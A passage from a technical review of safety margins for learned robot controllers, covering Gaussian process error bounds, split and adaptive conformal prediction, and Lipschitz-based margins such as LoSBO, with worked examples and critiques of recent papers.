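The formulas for the posterior mean and variance stay the same. Once the network is fixed, the result is an exact Gaussian process, so error bounds from kernel theory can apply. This is an advantage over ensembles and dropout, for which no comparable formula gives the scaling factor.

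Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, derive tighter bounds for noise that never exceeds a known size $\bar v$. They split the error into the part that would remain without noise and the part that the noise adds. If the function's RKHS norm is at most $B$, then at every input

$$|g(x)-\mu(x)| \leq \sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2-c} + \bar v\sum_i |w_i(x)|$$

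Here $w_i(x)$ is the weight of the $i$-th reading in the posterior mean, and $c$ is the smallest amount of the squared norm that the readings can account for, given the limit on the noise. Solving a quadratic programme gives the value of $c$. The bound holds with certainty. If the noise is also independent and has zero mean, a second version replaces the last term with $\bar v\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)\sum_i w_i(x)^2}$ and holds with probability $1-\delta$. The second version helps when many readings share the weight, because their noise partly cancels.

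In the earlier one-reading example, with a length scale of 1, $\bar v = 0.1$ and $B = 2$, the bound that holds with certainty is 0.94 at $x = 0.5$. The formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis gives 2.5. The version that holds with probability 0.95 gives 1.09, slightly worse than the certain bound, because there is only one reading and so nothing to average.

The experiments compared a squared exponential kernel with deep kernels on several simulated systems. The table gives average errors and bounds, summed over the state variables, for two models of cars.

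| System | Kernel | True error | Certain bound | 95% bound | Abbasi-Yadkori bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables | Ordinary | 0.12 | 2.13 | 1.06 | 9.61 |
| Three variables | Deep | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 2.82 |
| Five variables | Ordinary | 0.68 | 13.0 | 6.16 | 14.0 |
| Five variables | Deep | 0.06 | 1.43 | 0.40 | 4.34 |

Reed and colleagues say that their probabilistic bound is at least ten times smaller than earlier ones. This is roughly true with deep kernels, but with the ordinary kernel on the five-variable car, their bound is only about half the size of earlier ones. They also ran the Abbasi-Yadkori bound with a regression noise variance above 1, although that bound allows other values, so the comparison may understate how tight it can be.

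For a pendulum, the bounds gave a minimum probability of staying safe. Over one step, this was 0.999 with the 95% bound, 0.923 with the certain bound and 0.499 with an earlier certain bound by Hashimoto and colleagues. Over ten steps, the 95% bound still gave 0.999, but the certain bound gives about 0.23 because its failure probabilities add up over the steps.

The 99.9% figure is less well supported than it appears. The theorem covers one input at a time, and the corollary for a region uses the largest of these bounds within it. This limits the failure probability only at each state separately, but the safety calculation requires the bound to hold at every state in the region at once. The bound that holds with certainty doesn't have this problem.

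The probabilistic bound also requires the weights $w_i(x)$ to be independent of the noise in the readings. Reed and colleagues suggest training the network on a large data set and using a small part of that set for the Gaussian process. The features, and therefore the weights, would then depend on the noise in those readings. Keeping separate readings for the Gaussian process would avoid this.

Both bounds need a valid $B$ for the deep kernel. Reed and colleagues use the norm bound for the ordinary kernel and argue that it is reasonable to expect the deep kernel's norm to be no larger, but do not prove it. This assumption can fail because every function in a deep kernel's RKHS depends on $x$ only through the features $\psi(x)$. If the network gives the same features to speeds of 2 and 4 metres per second but the drag differs between them, the true function is outside the space and no finite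 $B$ is valid. A reading at 2 metres per second then reduces the posterior variance at 4 by the same amount, so the model's uncertainty is low at a speed where its prediction may be badly wrong.

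## Safety margins that do not depend on the model class

The posterior standard deviation, ensemble disagreement and the other estimates described so far all come from the model itself, so they can be small where the model is badly wrong. An engineer can instead use the model only for its predictions and derive the safety margin separately. Conformal prediction builds the margin from the sizes of the model's past errors. Another method derives it from a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the unknown function can change. Both methods work with any model, including a neural network with a single output.

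### Coverage from ranks

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. In the most widely used form, split conformal prediction, an engineer trains the model on one part of her data and keeps the rest as a calibration set. For each calibration example she computes a nonconformity score, usually the absolute error of the prediction. She can't compute these scores on the training examples, because a flexible network may fit them exactly and still predict badly elsewhere.

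Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the next prediction, which she doesn't know yet. The method assumes that all $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, so that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. Let

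$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and let $q$ be the $r$-th smallest calibration score. The new score is at most $q$ exactly when fewer than $r$ calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank among all $n+1$ scores is at most $r$. Therefore

$$\Pr(S_{n+1} \leq q) = \frac{r}{n+1} \geq 1-\alpha$$

Ties can only raise this probability. The proof does not depend on any property of the model or on the shape of the error distribution. A poor model has the same coverage as a good one, but its errors are larger, so $q$ is larger too.

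For a safety filter, the relevant error is in $B$, the predicted value of $h(x_{k+1}) - (1-\gamma)h(x_k)$. After each calibration step, the engineer records the absolute difference between $B$ and the true value. This gives one number per step, even for a drone with 12 state variables, and she doesn't have to work out how errors in the separate variables combine in $h$. She then uses the bound $q$ as the margin $m$ in the test $B - m \geq 0$.

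With 99 calibration errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, $r = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.08. In the wall example at the start, the medium approach had a predicted value of 0.12, and a margin of 0.2 blocked it. A margin of 0.08 lets it pass with 0.04 to spare, but an action with a predicted value of 0.05 still fails.

Only overestimates of $B$ endanger the robot, so the engineer can also rank the signed errors (prediction minus truth), which usually gives a smaller margin. If the errors are symmetric around zero, the 95th smallest signed error is about as large as the 90th smallest absolute error.

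### The size of the calibration set

The $r$-th smallest score exists only if $r \leq n$, which Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) write as $n \geq (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*. The engineer needs at least 19 scores for $\alpha = 0.05$ and at least 999 for $\alpha = 0.001$. With 18 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, $r$ is 19, so the only valid margin is infinite.

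A 95% guarantee over 300 steps takes at least 5,999 calibration errors, because the union bound allows each step a failure probability of only 1 in 6,000. If the engineer instead scores each whole trajectory by its largest error, she needs only 19 trajectories for the same guarantee. That is still 5,700 steps, so she saves little flying time. The main benefit is that the errors within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, as long as the trajectories are exchangeable.

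At the minimum size, the margin is the largest error seen, and it varies a lot from one calibration set to another. The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the coverage for a given set is a random draw from a Beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $n+1-r$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, about 14% of calibration sets with 19 errors give a margin whose true coverage is below 90%, compared with about 2.5% of sets with 99 errors. An engineer who will calibrate only once has good reason to collect more than the minimum.

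### Average coverage and local coverage

Suppose a drone is hard to predict in a tenth of the states it visits, perhaps those close to the ground. An interval could have 90% coverage even if it missed the true value in all of those states, provided it contained the true value in all the others.

For example, suppose the errors are at most 0.05 in easy states and at least 0.5 in hard ones. With 99 calibration errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If at most nine errors come from hard states, which happens for about 46% of calibration sets, the margin is 0.05 or less and every error in a hard state exceeds it. For the other sets, the margin is at least 0.5, at least ten times what the easy states need. Neither margin suits the drone, even though coverage averaged over both cases meets the guarantee.

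The average also includes predictions for actions that the filter rejects. If the filter permits one action in ten, an overall miss rate of 5% could mean misses for half of the permitted actions. The miss rate is probably higher among permitted actions, because an action is more likely to pass when the model overestimates its safety.

The engineer would prefer 95% coverage at each state separately. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can guarantee this with useful intervals unless it makes further assumptions. If the inputs vary continuously and a method has 95% coverage at almost every input for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because a finite data set almost certainly has no reading at the exact state in question. The function could have a spike there too narrow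 for any reading to have hit, and no finite interval covers every possible spike.

Coverage within a few large groups is still possible. An engineer who can identify the hard states in advance can calibrate them separately, which requires at least 19 errors from those states for $\alpha = 0.05$. In safe learning, however, the hardest states are often those the robot has not yet visited.

### Scaled scores

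A partial remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how large it was likely to be. Let $\sigma(x)$ be any such estimate, fitted without the calibration set. The score is

$$S_i = \frac{|\text{error}_i|}{\sigma(x_i)}$$

and the margin at a new state is $q\,\sigma(x)$, where $q$ is again the $r$-th smallest score. The rank argument applies to these scores unchanged, so average coverage holds however bad $\sigma$ is.

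In the drone example, suppose the errors reach 0.05 in easy states and 0.5 in hard ones, while an ensemble's disagreement is 0.01 and 0.1. The largest errors are five times the disagreement in both cases, so no scaled score exceeds 5. With $q = 5$, the margins are 0.05 and 0.5, equal to the largest errors. If the disagreement were ten times smaller everywhere, $q$ would be ten times larger and the margins would not change.

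Every uncertainty estimate in the earlier sections can be used this way, including the posterior standard deviation. The number $q$ replaces the scaling factor $\beta$, and the engineer can compute it without an RKHS norm. An evidential network also becomes usable when its uncertainties are ranked correctly but have the wrong size.

Scaling the margin by the ensemble's disagreement cannot correct a wrong ranking of the states. If the ensemble's members share an error in the hard states and so disagree by only 0.01, the scores there are 50 or more. The choice is then the same as before, between a margin of 0.05 in every state and a margin of at least 0.5 in every state. A scaled margin also usually varies with the control input, which makes the filter's search for a permitted input harder.

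### Conformal robustness

The barrier condition of Hsu and Tsukamoto uses a conformal bound for whole trajectories. Their system runs in continuous time, and the score of a calibration trajectory is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the state at any moment. If $\hat F(x,u)$ is the learned rate of change and $q$ the conformal bound on these scores, the controller may use an input $u$ if

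$$\nabla h(x)\cdot \hat F(x,u) + \gamma h(x) - |\nabla h(x)|\,q \geq 0$$

This is the constraint from Wang and colleagues' quadrotor method with $q$ in place of $\beta\sigma(x)$. As long as the model's error stays at or below $q$, the true $h$ satisfies the barrier condition, so $h(x(t)) \geq h(x(0))\,e^{-\gamma t}$ and a system that starts safe stays safe. The new trajectory's score is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it is, the error bound holds for the whole duration. The system therefore stays safe throughout with at least that probability. The same reasoning with a Lyapunov function guarantees stability, meaning that the state approaches its target at a stated rate.

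Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the method on four simulated systems.

| System | Property tested | Duration | $\alpha$ | Bound $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | stability | 5 s | 0.10 | 0.196 |
| Adaptive cruise control | safety | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.102 |
| Car steering round an obstacle | safety | 10 s | 0.10 | 0.554 |
| Cart and pole | stability | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.144 |

In each case, the controller with the margin kept the required property, while the same type of controller without the margin violated it on at least some trajectories. In the cruise-control task, a car with a target speed of 20 metres per second follows one driving at 15. The distance between them in metres must never fall below the following car's speed in metres per second, so the barrier function is the distance minus the speed. With the paper's $\gamma = 2$, subtracting the margin amounts to about 7 centimetres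 of extra distance, which was enough to prevent the violations.

The steering example has a far larger margin. The car drives at 1 metre per second, so an error bound of 0.554 is more than half its speed. A constant bound has to cover the worst moment of nearly every trajectory, so the car must allow for an error of that size even where its model is accurate.

The tests are too small to check the stated probabilities. The pendulum and cruise-control tests each had 30 trajectories, and even 30 successes out of 30 would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence. All four models came from sparse regression, which selects a few terms from a list of candidate formulas. The theorem also covers neural-network models, but the experiments did not test one.

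The last two examples use neural networks as the barrier and Lyapunov functions. Training such a network only reduces violations of the condition at sampled states, so some violations can remain. Hsu and Tsukamoto address this case with a separate result, which bounds the violations using a second calibration set and guarantees safety only if the violations are small enough compared with $h$. They report no second calibration for these two systems, so the stated guarantees do not fully cover them.

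The proofs also require exact observations of the state's rate of change, and the scores of the calibration trajectories and the new trajectory must be exchangeable. The calibration trajectories may come from other controllers, but exchangeability is then a strong assumption.

### Conformal reachability

An engineer can check a finished control policy in advance instead of correcting the controller at every moment. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ReCORS. A neural network predicts the next state, and repeated predictions give a path from each starting state. Conformal prediction supplies a radius for every step, and the regions of that radius around the predicted states form a tube. A starting state passes the check if its tube touches no unsafe state.

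The radii must hold jointly for all $K$ steps. One way to ensure this is to calibrate each step separately with failure probability $\alpha/K$ and apply the union bound. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 calibration trajectories. With these values, the rank formula gives a radius at each step equal to the second largest of the 1,000 errors for $K = 50$ and the largest for $K = 100$. For $K > 100$, this method gives no finite radius.

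The other way, which Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues developed, gives a whole trajectory the score

$$S = \max(w_1 s_1, \dots, w_K s_K)$$

where $s_t$ is the error at step $t$ and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. If $q$ is the conformal bound on $S$, the radius at step $t$ is $q/w_t$. Suppose the errors are about 0.1 at the first of two steps and 0.4 at the second. Equal weights would give both steps a radius of about 0.4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both weighted errors are about 0.08, and the radii are 0.1 and 0.4. Ma and colleagues used 100 of the calibration trajectories to choose the weights and the other 900 to compute $q$.

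They then checked 2,000 new starting states. If $V$ of $N$ states pass, their theorem gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \geq \left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

The square-root term accounts for checking only a sample of the starting states. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is at most 0.83 even if all 2,000 states pass, so at best the guarantee still allows about one trajectory in six to fail.

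The theorem requires the tube to contain the true trajectory with probability $1-\alpha$ from every fixed starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, and the impossibility result rules out the stronger guarantee in general. Subtracting $\alpha$ instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$ fixes the bound, because a trajectory can be unsafe only if its starting state fails the check or the trajectory leaves its tube. The bound then falls from 0.829 to 0.826 if every state passes the check, and from 0.40 to 0.35 if half of them pass.

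ReCORS trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the tube inside the safety limits. Because the conformal calculation is not differentiable, a second network predicts a radius for each state and action during training. The predicted radius resembles a scaled score, but the final check uses thresholds from the calibration set. Training starts with a short horizon and lengthens it as the policy becomes provably safe. The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, including a cart and pole, lane following, drones and two standard safety benchmarks.

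On the cart and pole, none of the five existing methods that Ma and colleagues compared had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second). ReCORS guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). Two of the other methods matched its guarantees on the drone tasks, but only because their drones barely moved, and they earned almost no reward. On some tasks, other methods earned more reward than ReCORS but had much weaker guarantees.

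The two ways of computing the radii gave nearly the same guarantees in most tasks, and the union bound did better on a two-dimensional drone. Ma and colleagues attribute the similarity to the best weights being almost equal, which they treat as the union bound. But equal weights alone do not explain the agreement, because the two calculations differ. Equal weights give a radius based on the 811th smallest of 900 trajectory scores, while the union bound for 50 steps uses the 999th smallest of 1,000 errors at each step.

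For safe learning, the most important limitation of ReCORS is that its certificate covers only the final policy. Before that, ReCORS trains its dynamics model on random actions and then on data from policies it has not yet verified, with a million simulated steps for the cart and pole. A real robot would need a simulator or other protection during this training.

### A Lipschitz constant and a noise limit

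Fiedler and colleagues propose a margin that holds at every input and needs no probability. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), changes one line of SafeOpt. As before, $g$ is the unknown function and $c$ its safety threshold. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $g$ and a number $E$ that the measurement noise never exceeds in size. After a reading $y$ at input $x'$, LoSBO adds every input $x$ with

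$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \geq c$$

to the safe set.

The reading $y$ is the true value $g(x')$ plus noise of at most $E$, so $g(x') \geq y - E$. The function can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so $g(x) \geq y - E - L\,|x-x'| \geq c$. The algorithm starts from inputs that the engineer knows to be safe and only tries inputs in the safe set, so it never tries an unsafe one.

With $y = 1$, $E = 0.1$, $L = 2$ and $c = 0$, one reading lets LoSBO certify every input within a distance of $0.9/2 = 0.45$. SafeOpt's radius was 0.40 for the same reading and Lipschitz constant with $\beta = 2$. The two radii are not directly comparable, because the noise in the SafeOpt example was normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 and therefore unbounded. With $E = 0.3$, or three standard deviations of that noise, LoSBO's radius is 0.35.

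LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose which safe input to try next. A wrong kernel or length scale may waste trials but can't make them unsafe. The engineer can therefore refit the kernel during the experiment and set $\beta$ to whatever value works best. Doing this in SafeOpt would void its guarantee.

A wrong noise limit is more serious. The safe set never shrinks, so one reading with an upward error larger than $E$ can add unsafe inputs permanently. Near the threshold, noise can also push the reading at a safe input below $c$, and the operator may stop the machine unnecessarily. Setting $E$ to twice the true limit ensures that readings at newly certified inputs also stay above $c$.

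Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with SafeOpt using the computed $\beta$, which they call Real-$\beta$-SafeOpt, in the same test they used for their scaling factors. LoSBO tried no unsafe input. It failed to start exploring in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%. Real-$\beta$-SafeOpt with the true norm failed to start exploring in 30.40% of runs and reached 82.45%. LoSBO also did slightly better than SafeOpt with $\beta = 2$, which had unsafe runs.

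LoSBO's perfect safety follows from the proof, so it is not evidence that the assumptions hold in practice. The experiments set $L$ 10% above each true function's steepest slope on a fine grid and drew the noise from a known interval. The performance figures are more informative. LoSBO chose its trials with $\beta = 2$, which is too optimistic for these functions but harmless when safety does not depend on $\beta$.

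SafeOpt's proof that it will find the best safely reachable input doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, though they saw no such case in their experiments. LoSBO also needs a finite list of inputs, which becomes impractical with more than about three tuning parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, needs no such list. Each reading certifies a ball around its input as safe, so the algorithm can search each ball separately with ordinary optimisation software.

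### Lipschitz bounds on the error of a learned model

LoSBO bounds the unknown function. For a dynamics model, bounding the model's error is often better, because the error may change more slowly than the function. If the error is at most $e$ at a measured state and changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of distance, it is at most $e + L_e\rho$ at a distance $\rho$ from that state. With $e = 0.02$, $L_e = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the margin is 0.07. This margin grows with distance from the data, as a Gaussian process's posterior standard deviation does, but it can also be used with a neural network.

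Craig Knuth, Glen Chou and colleagues used this idea in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2021). Their planner keeps its paths within a region around the training data where the error bound is small. It also requires a feedback law, a rule that corrects the input at each step, to keep the real system close to the planned path. Their conditions for such a law to exist require at least as many control inputs as state variables, which excludes many robots. They demonstrated the method with learned models of a six-dimensional quadrotor and a seven-joint robot arm. When a planner used the same models without the error bound, the system could leave the planned path and become unsafe.

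One method estimates $L_e$ from data. The slope of the error between any two samples is a lower bound on $L_e$, so the largest observed slope is usually too small. The method therefore takes the largest slope from each of many batches of samples and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. If the fitted distribution has a finite upper endpoint, that endpoint is an estimate of $L_e$, and a confidence interval for it gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The method needs random samples from the whole region where the planner will rely on the model, so it suits a robot with a large existing data set but not one that has yet to find out which parts of the region are safe.

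### Who can know the Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues make the same objection to estimating $L$ for LoSBO. The estimate needs measurements that must already be safe. Data from a small safe region can show that a proposed value is too low, but not that it is high enough, because no set of readings excludes a steeper slope somewhere else. For example, if readings at two inputs 0.1 apart are 1.0 and 0.5, with $E = 0.1$, the true function changes by at least 0.3 between them. $L$ must then be at least 3, which rules out a proposed value of 2.

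The number therefore has to come from outside the experiment. Fiedler and colleagues (2025) suggest using physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation, and say that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. Physics can often bound the dynamics. For example, an engineer who knows a drone's size and top speed can bound how steeply its drag rises with speed. If the drag's slope is at most 0.3 and she computes that the network's slope is at most 0.4, the slope of their difference is at most 0.7, so she can set $L_e = 0.7$ without any flights.

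Bounding how fast a controller's performance changes with its settings is harder. In the earlier example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant $a$ at every step, a Lipschitz constant for the final deviation as a function of $a$ must be at least 100 million. The engineer might guess a far smaller number, and the resulting bound would fail at the border between safe and unsafe settings. A function with a jump, such as a force that appears on contact with the ground, has no Lipschitz constant.

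A Lipschitz constant is still easier to judge than an RKHS norm, and overestimating it does less harm. If $L$ is 20 instead of 2, the certified radius in the example falls from 0.45 to 0.045, but it stays above zero whenever $y - E$ is above the threshold. An excessive norm bound can stop exploration altogether. A large $L$ does slow exploration, since 20 steps of 0.045 cover only 0.9, and the slowdown quickly gets worse with more inputs. Doubling $L$ halves the radius of each ball, so covering a region with four tuning parameters takes about 16 times as many readings.

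Both kinds of margin replace assumptions about kernels, priors and network architectures with other assumptions. Conformal prediction needs future errors to be exchangeable with the calibration errors, and a controller that changes its behaviour as it learns can break this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, coverage holds only on average. A Lipschitz margin doesn't depend on how the controller chose its data, but $L$ and $E$ have to be valid everywhere the robot might go, including places without measurements.

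## Safety margins when the learner changes its own data

A safe learner uses the data it collects to change its behavior, so its later errors may not be exchangeable with its earlier ones. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction correct the safety margin whenever an error exceeds it, which gives a weaker guarantee than conformal prediction provides for exchangeable errors.

### How learning breaks exchangeability

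The most obvious cause is that the controller moves to new states. Suppose a drone's calibration flights, at up to 3 metres per second, gave a margin of 0.08. Once the controller learns that speed earns reward, it flies at 8 metres per second, where its drag model is less accurate, but the margin is still based on the slower flights.

The engineer also refits the model as data arrive, so the old scores measure the errors of a model she no longer uses. If the new model is better everywhere, the old scores only make the margin wider than necessary. But a neural network retrained on thousands of new readings near hovering may become worse at top speed. She can't fix this by recomputing the errors on the old readings with the new model, because it was trained on those readings.

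The planner favours actions that look good, and some look good because the model is wrong about them. Suppose ten inputs are equally safe and the errors in their predicted safety values are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A margin of 0.196 covers 95% of these errors, so the model has a 2.5% chance of overestimating any given input's safety by more than the margin. For the input with the highest predicted safety, the chance is 22%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in the choice between whole policies, where picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours those whose estimated risk is too low.

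The calibration errors already include this bias if the same planner chose the calibration actions, but the bias changes whenever the planner or the model does. A safety filter is sensitive to such changes. When it replaces a rejected input with the closest permitted one, that input usually has $B - m = 0$, so any overestimate larger than $m$ breaks the barrier condition.

### Correcting the margin after each miss

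The usual remedy comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Control engineers often call it adaptive conformal prediction. The margin at step $k$ is the $1-\alpha_k$ quantile of the past scores, and after each step the controller updates $\alpha_k$:

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \delta(\alpha - e_k)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\delta$ is a step size. The number $e_k$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin, and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_k$ and so widens the next margin, while a hit raises $\alpha_k$ slightly and narrows it. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_k$ by 0.0475 and a hit raises it by 0.0025, so 19 hits offset one miss. (The 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues prints the right formula but says that a larger $\alpha_k$ gives a larger region, which is the wrong way round.)

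Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives the average miss rate exactly:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} e_k - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{T\delta}$$

Gibbs and Candès make the margin infinite when $\alpha_k$ is below 0, so a miss is then impossible and $\alpha_k$ must rise. When $\alpha_k$ is above 1, the interval is empty and every step is a miss. It follows that $\alpha_k$ always stays between $-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, and therefore

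$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} e_k - \alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\delta}{T\delta}$$

This bound holds for any sequence of errors, including errors that the controller's own actions influence. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 300 steps, the right-hand side is 0.067, so the bound, taken at face value, would allow a miss rate of nearly 12% against a target of 5%.

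The proof gives a tighter safety bound. The miss rate exceeds the target only if $\alpha_{T+1}$ is below $\alpha_1$, and $\alpha_{T+1}$ cannot fall below $-\delta$, so the excess is at most $(\alpha_1+\delta)/(T\delta)$. Here that is 0.0067, or no more than 17 misses in 300 steps. The 0.067 bound is relevant only when there are fewer misses than the target allows.

A smaller step size weakens the guarantee over short periods, while a larger one makes the margin swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept $\alpha_k$ fairly stable. With that value, the miss rate over 300 steps could be as high as 8.7%.

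The proof requires the infinite margin, but it is hard to use on a robot. With $\delta = 0.05$, two misses at the start lower $\alpha_k$ from 0.05 to 0.0025 and then to −0.045. The margin is then infinite for 18 steps, during which no input passes the filter and the robot needs a backup controller. Replacing infinity with the largest past error can invalidate the bound. For example, if a drone accelerates and each error is larger than the last, that margin fails at every step.

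Even when the bound holds, misses can cluster where they do the most harm. Suppose a drone flies fast for 300 steps, with errors between 0.2 and 0.5, and then hovers for 200 steps with errors below 0.05. If $\alpha_k$ is 0.05 when the hover begins, it rises to 0.55 by the end, because every hovering error is within the margin. The margin is then the 225th smallest of 500 errors, and only 25 of the 300 errors from fast flight are that small. When the drone speeds up again, about 92% of its errors exceed the margin at first, and it takes at least 11 misses to bring $\alpha_k$ back to 0.05. The average miss rate can still satisfy the bound because the hits during the hover offset these misses.

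Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 shares, with a target miss rate of 10%. The adaptive version stayed close to the target on all 12, while a fixed $\alpha$ clearly failed on the four they plot, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they point out that this result assumes a model that is never refitted, a known amount of change in the data, and a particular kind of random process. A safe learner would rarely meet these assumptions, and the later paper removes them.

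### Scores from the barrier condition

The 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues applies the adaptive update to the barrier condition. The score is again the absolute error in the predicted value $B$, now recorded after every step of learning. It contains both the model's error and the random noise, so the engineer does not need separate margins for the two. The current quantile $S$ of the scores serves as the safety margin:

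$$B(x_k,u_k) - S \geq 0$$

At the start of each episode, the controller draws random model weights from a distribution around the fitted weights, and the planner treats the resulting model as true. This method, Thompson sampling, makes the robot explore because models that the data have not yet ruled out lead to different plans. The controller refits the model after every episode. This procedure therefore has all three causes of broken exchangeability.

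In the first simulation, a mobile robot travels around a circular obstacle of radius 0.6 to reach a goal, while an unmodelled, position-dependent drift pushes it off course. The safety function is $h = |x|^2 - 0.36$, where $|x|$ is the robot's distance from the obstacle's centre. The second simulation is a pendulum that has to stay upright. Its true mass and length are both 1, but the known model uses 1.2 for each. With angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the safety function is $h = 1 - \theta^2 - \omega^2/4 - \theta\omega/2$, which allows angles up to about 66 degrees.

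Zhou and colleagues ran 10 learning processes of 50 episodes with each of three models and recorded the lowest value of $h$ over all training episodes.

| Model | Mobile robot | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian process | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.34 ± 0.1 |
| Random Fourier features | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.017 ± 0.007 |
| Quadrature Fourier features | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.009 ± 0.005 |

Every value is positive, so the controllers stayed safe with all three models, but they came very close to the limit. For the mobile robot, an $h$ of 0.008 means a distance of about 0.007 from the obstacle, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise in a single step (0.01 in each direction).

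The size of the margin explains both facts. If the model were exact, the noise in $h$ near the obstacle would have a standard deviation of 0.012, and $S$ would be about 0.024 for $\alpha = 0.05$. With the paper's $\gamma = 0.5$, a robot that passed as close to the obstacle as the filter allowed would stay near $h = 2S$, or 0.047. That is almost four standard deviations from a collision, so a collision is unlikely at any given step. But a few unlucky steps in 15,000 are enough to bring the lowest value of $h$ down to around 0.01.

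The Gaussian process kept the pendulum much further from the limit than the other models did. It was also the first to match the reward of a controller with the true dynamics, but its final reward was lower than with either set of features, so it may have explored less. Even with a margin that works with any model, the robot's behavior depends on which model it uses.

The paper also compares the full method with the planner alone and with a barrier condition that has no margin, all using quadrature features. In the plotted paths, the mobile robot hits the obstacle under both alternatives, and the pendulum leaves its safe set. The paper plots individual paths and reports no violation rates, so the results show that the margin can prevent a collision but not how often it does.

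Another theoretical result bounds the regret, which is the total performance lost during learning compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on average regret per episode shrinks. It contains neither $\alpha$ nor the margin, so it does not show how much the filter reduces performance.

### What the barrier scores leave open

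Zhou and colleagues cite deep networks as a reason to want a margin that does not depend on the model, but they did not test a network. All three of their models use a kernel or approximate one. The long-run bound would hold for a network too, since it holds for any sequence of errors. The size of the margin and its behaviour after a refit are less certain. In ridge regression on fixed features, a few new readings hardly change predictions that many old readings support. But retraining a network can change its predictions even at states where no new data arrived, and the adaptive margin would widen only after the resulting misses.

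The other gap is in the theorem, which states that an input with $B - S \geq 0$ satisfies the barrier condition with probability $1-\alpha$ at that step. The proof takes this probability from conformal prediction with exchangeable scores. But the method uses the adaptive update because the scores are not exchangeable, and that update guarantees only an average over many steps. In the hovering example, the average was on target while the miss probability at some steps was 92%. The paper also does not report $\delta$, so readers cannot calculate the bound for its 300-step episodes. Its algorithm has no backup controller for steps where no input satisfies $B - S \geq 0$.

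In July 2026 Zhou and colleagues published the follow-up on the cart-pole and the quadrotor. It uses the same scores and update. The theorem again gives a per-step probability, and the models again approximate a kernel.

The new evidence is mainly the larger number of experiments, 100 per system compared with 10 learning processes per model in the 2025 paper. A learner with neither barrier condition nor margin was unsafe in every experiment, with an average lowest $h$ of −1.69 for the cart and −0.26 for the quadrotor. With the margin, the averages were 0.042 and 0.010. The quadrotor's lowest $h$ had a standard deviation of 0.026, more than twice its average. Since 98 of its 100 values were positive, either a few experiments stayed well clear of the limit or the two unsafe ones went far past it. The count alone doesn't show which happened, and the two cases would have very different implications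 for a real drone.

### Networks that adapt in flight

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does use a deep network. The four-layer network predicts the forces missing from a quadcopter's known model, and the controller adjusts all of the network's weights during flight. The controller also plans ten steps ahead, which raises two problems for the adaptive update.

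The controller measures the state but not its rate of change, so it can't observe the model's error at any one instant. Cherenson and Panagou therefore use accumulated error as the score. This is the largest difference between the state's actual and predicted movement over any part of the last half second.

The other problem is delay, since the score for a plan is known only when the plan's half second is over. With plans starting at every step, the controller keeps ten thresholds and updates them in turn, each once every ten steps. When a score arrives, it updates the threshold that it had used for that period:

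$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(e - \alpha)$$

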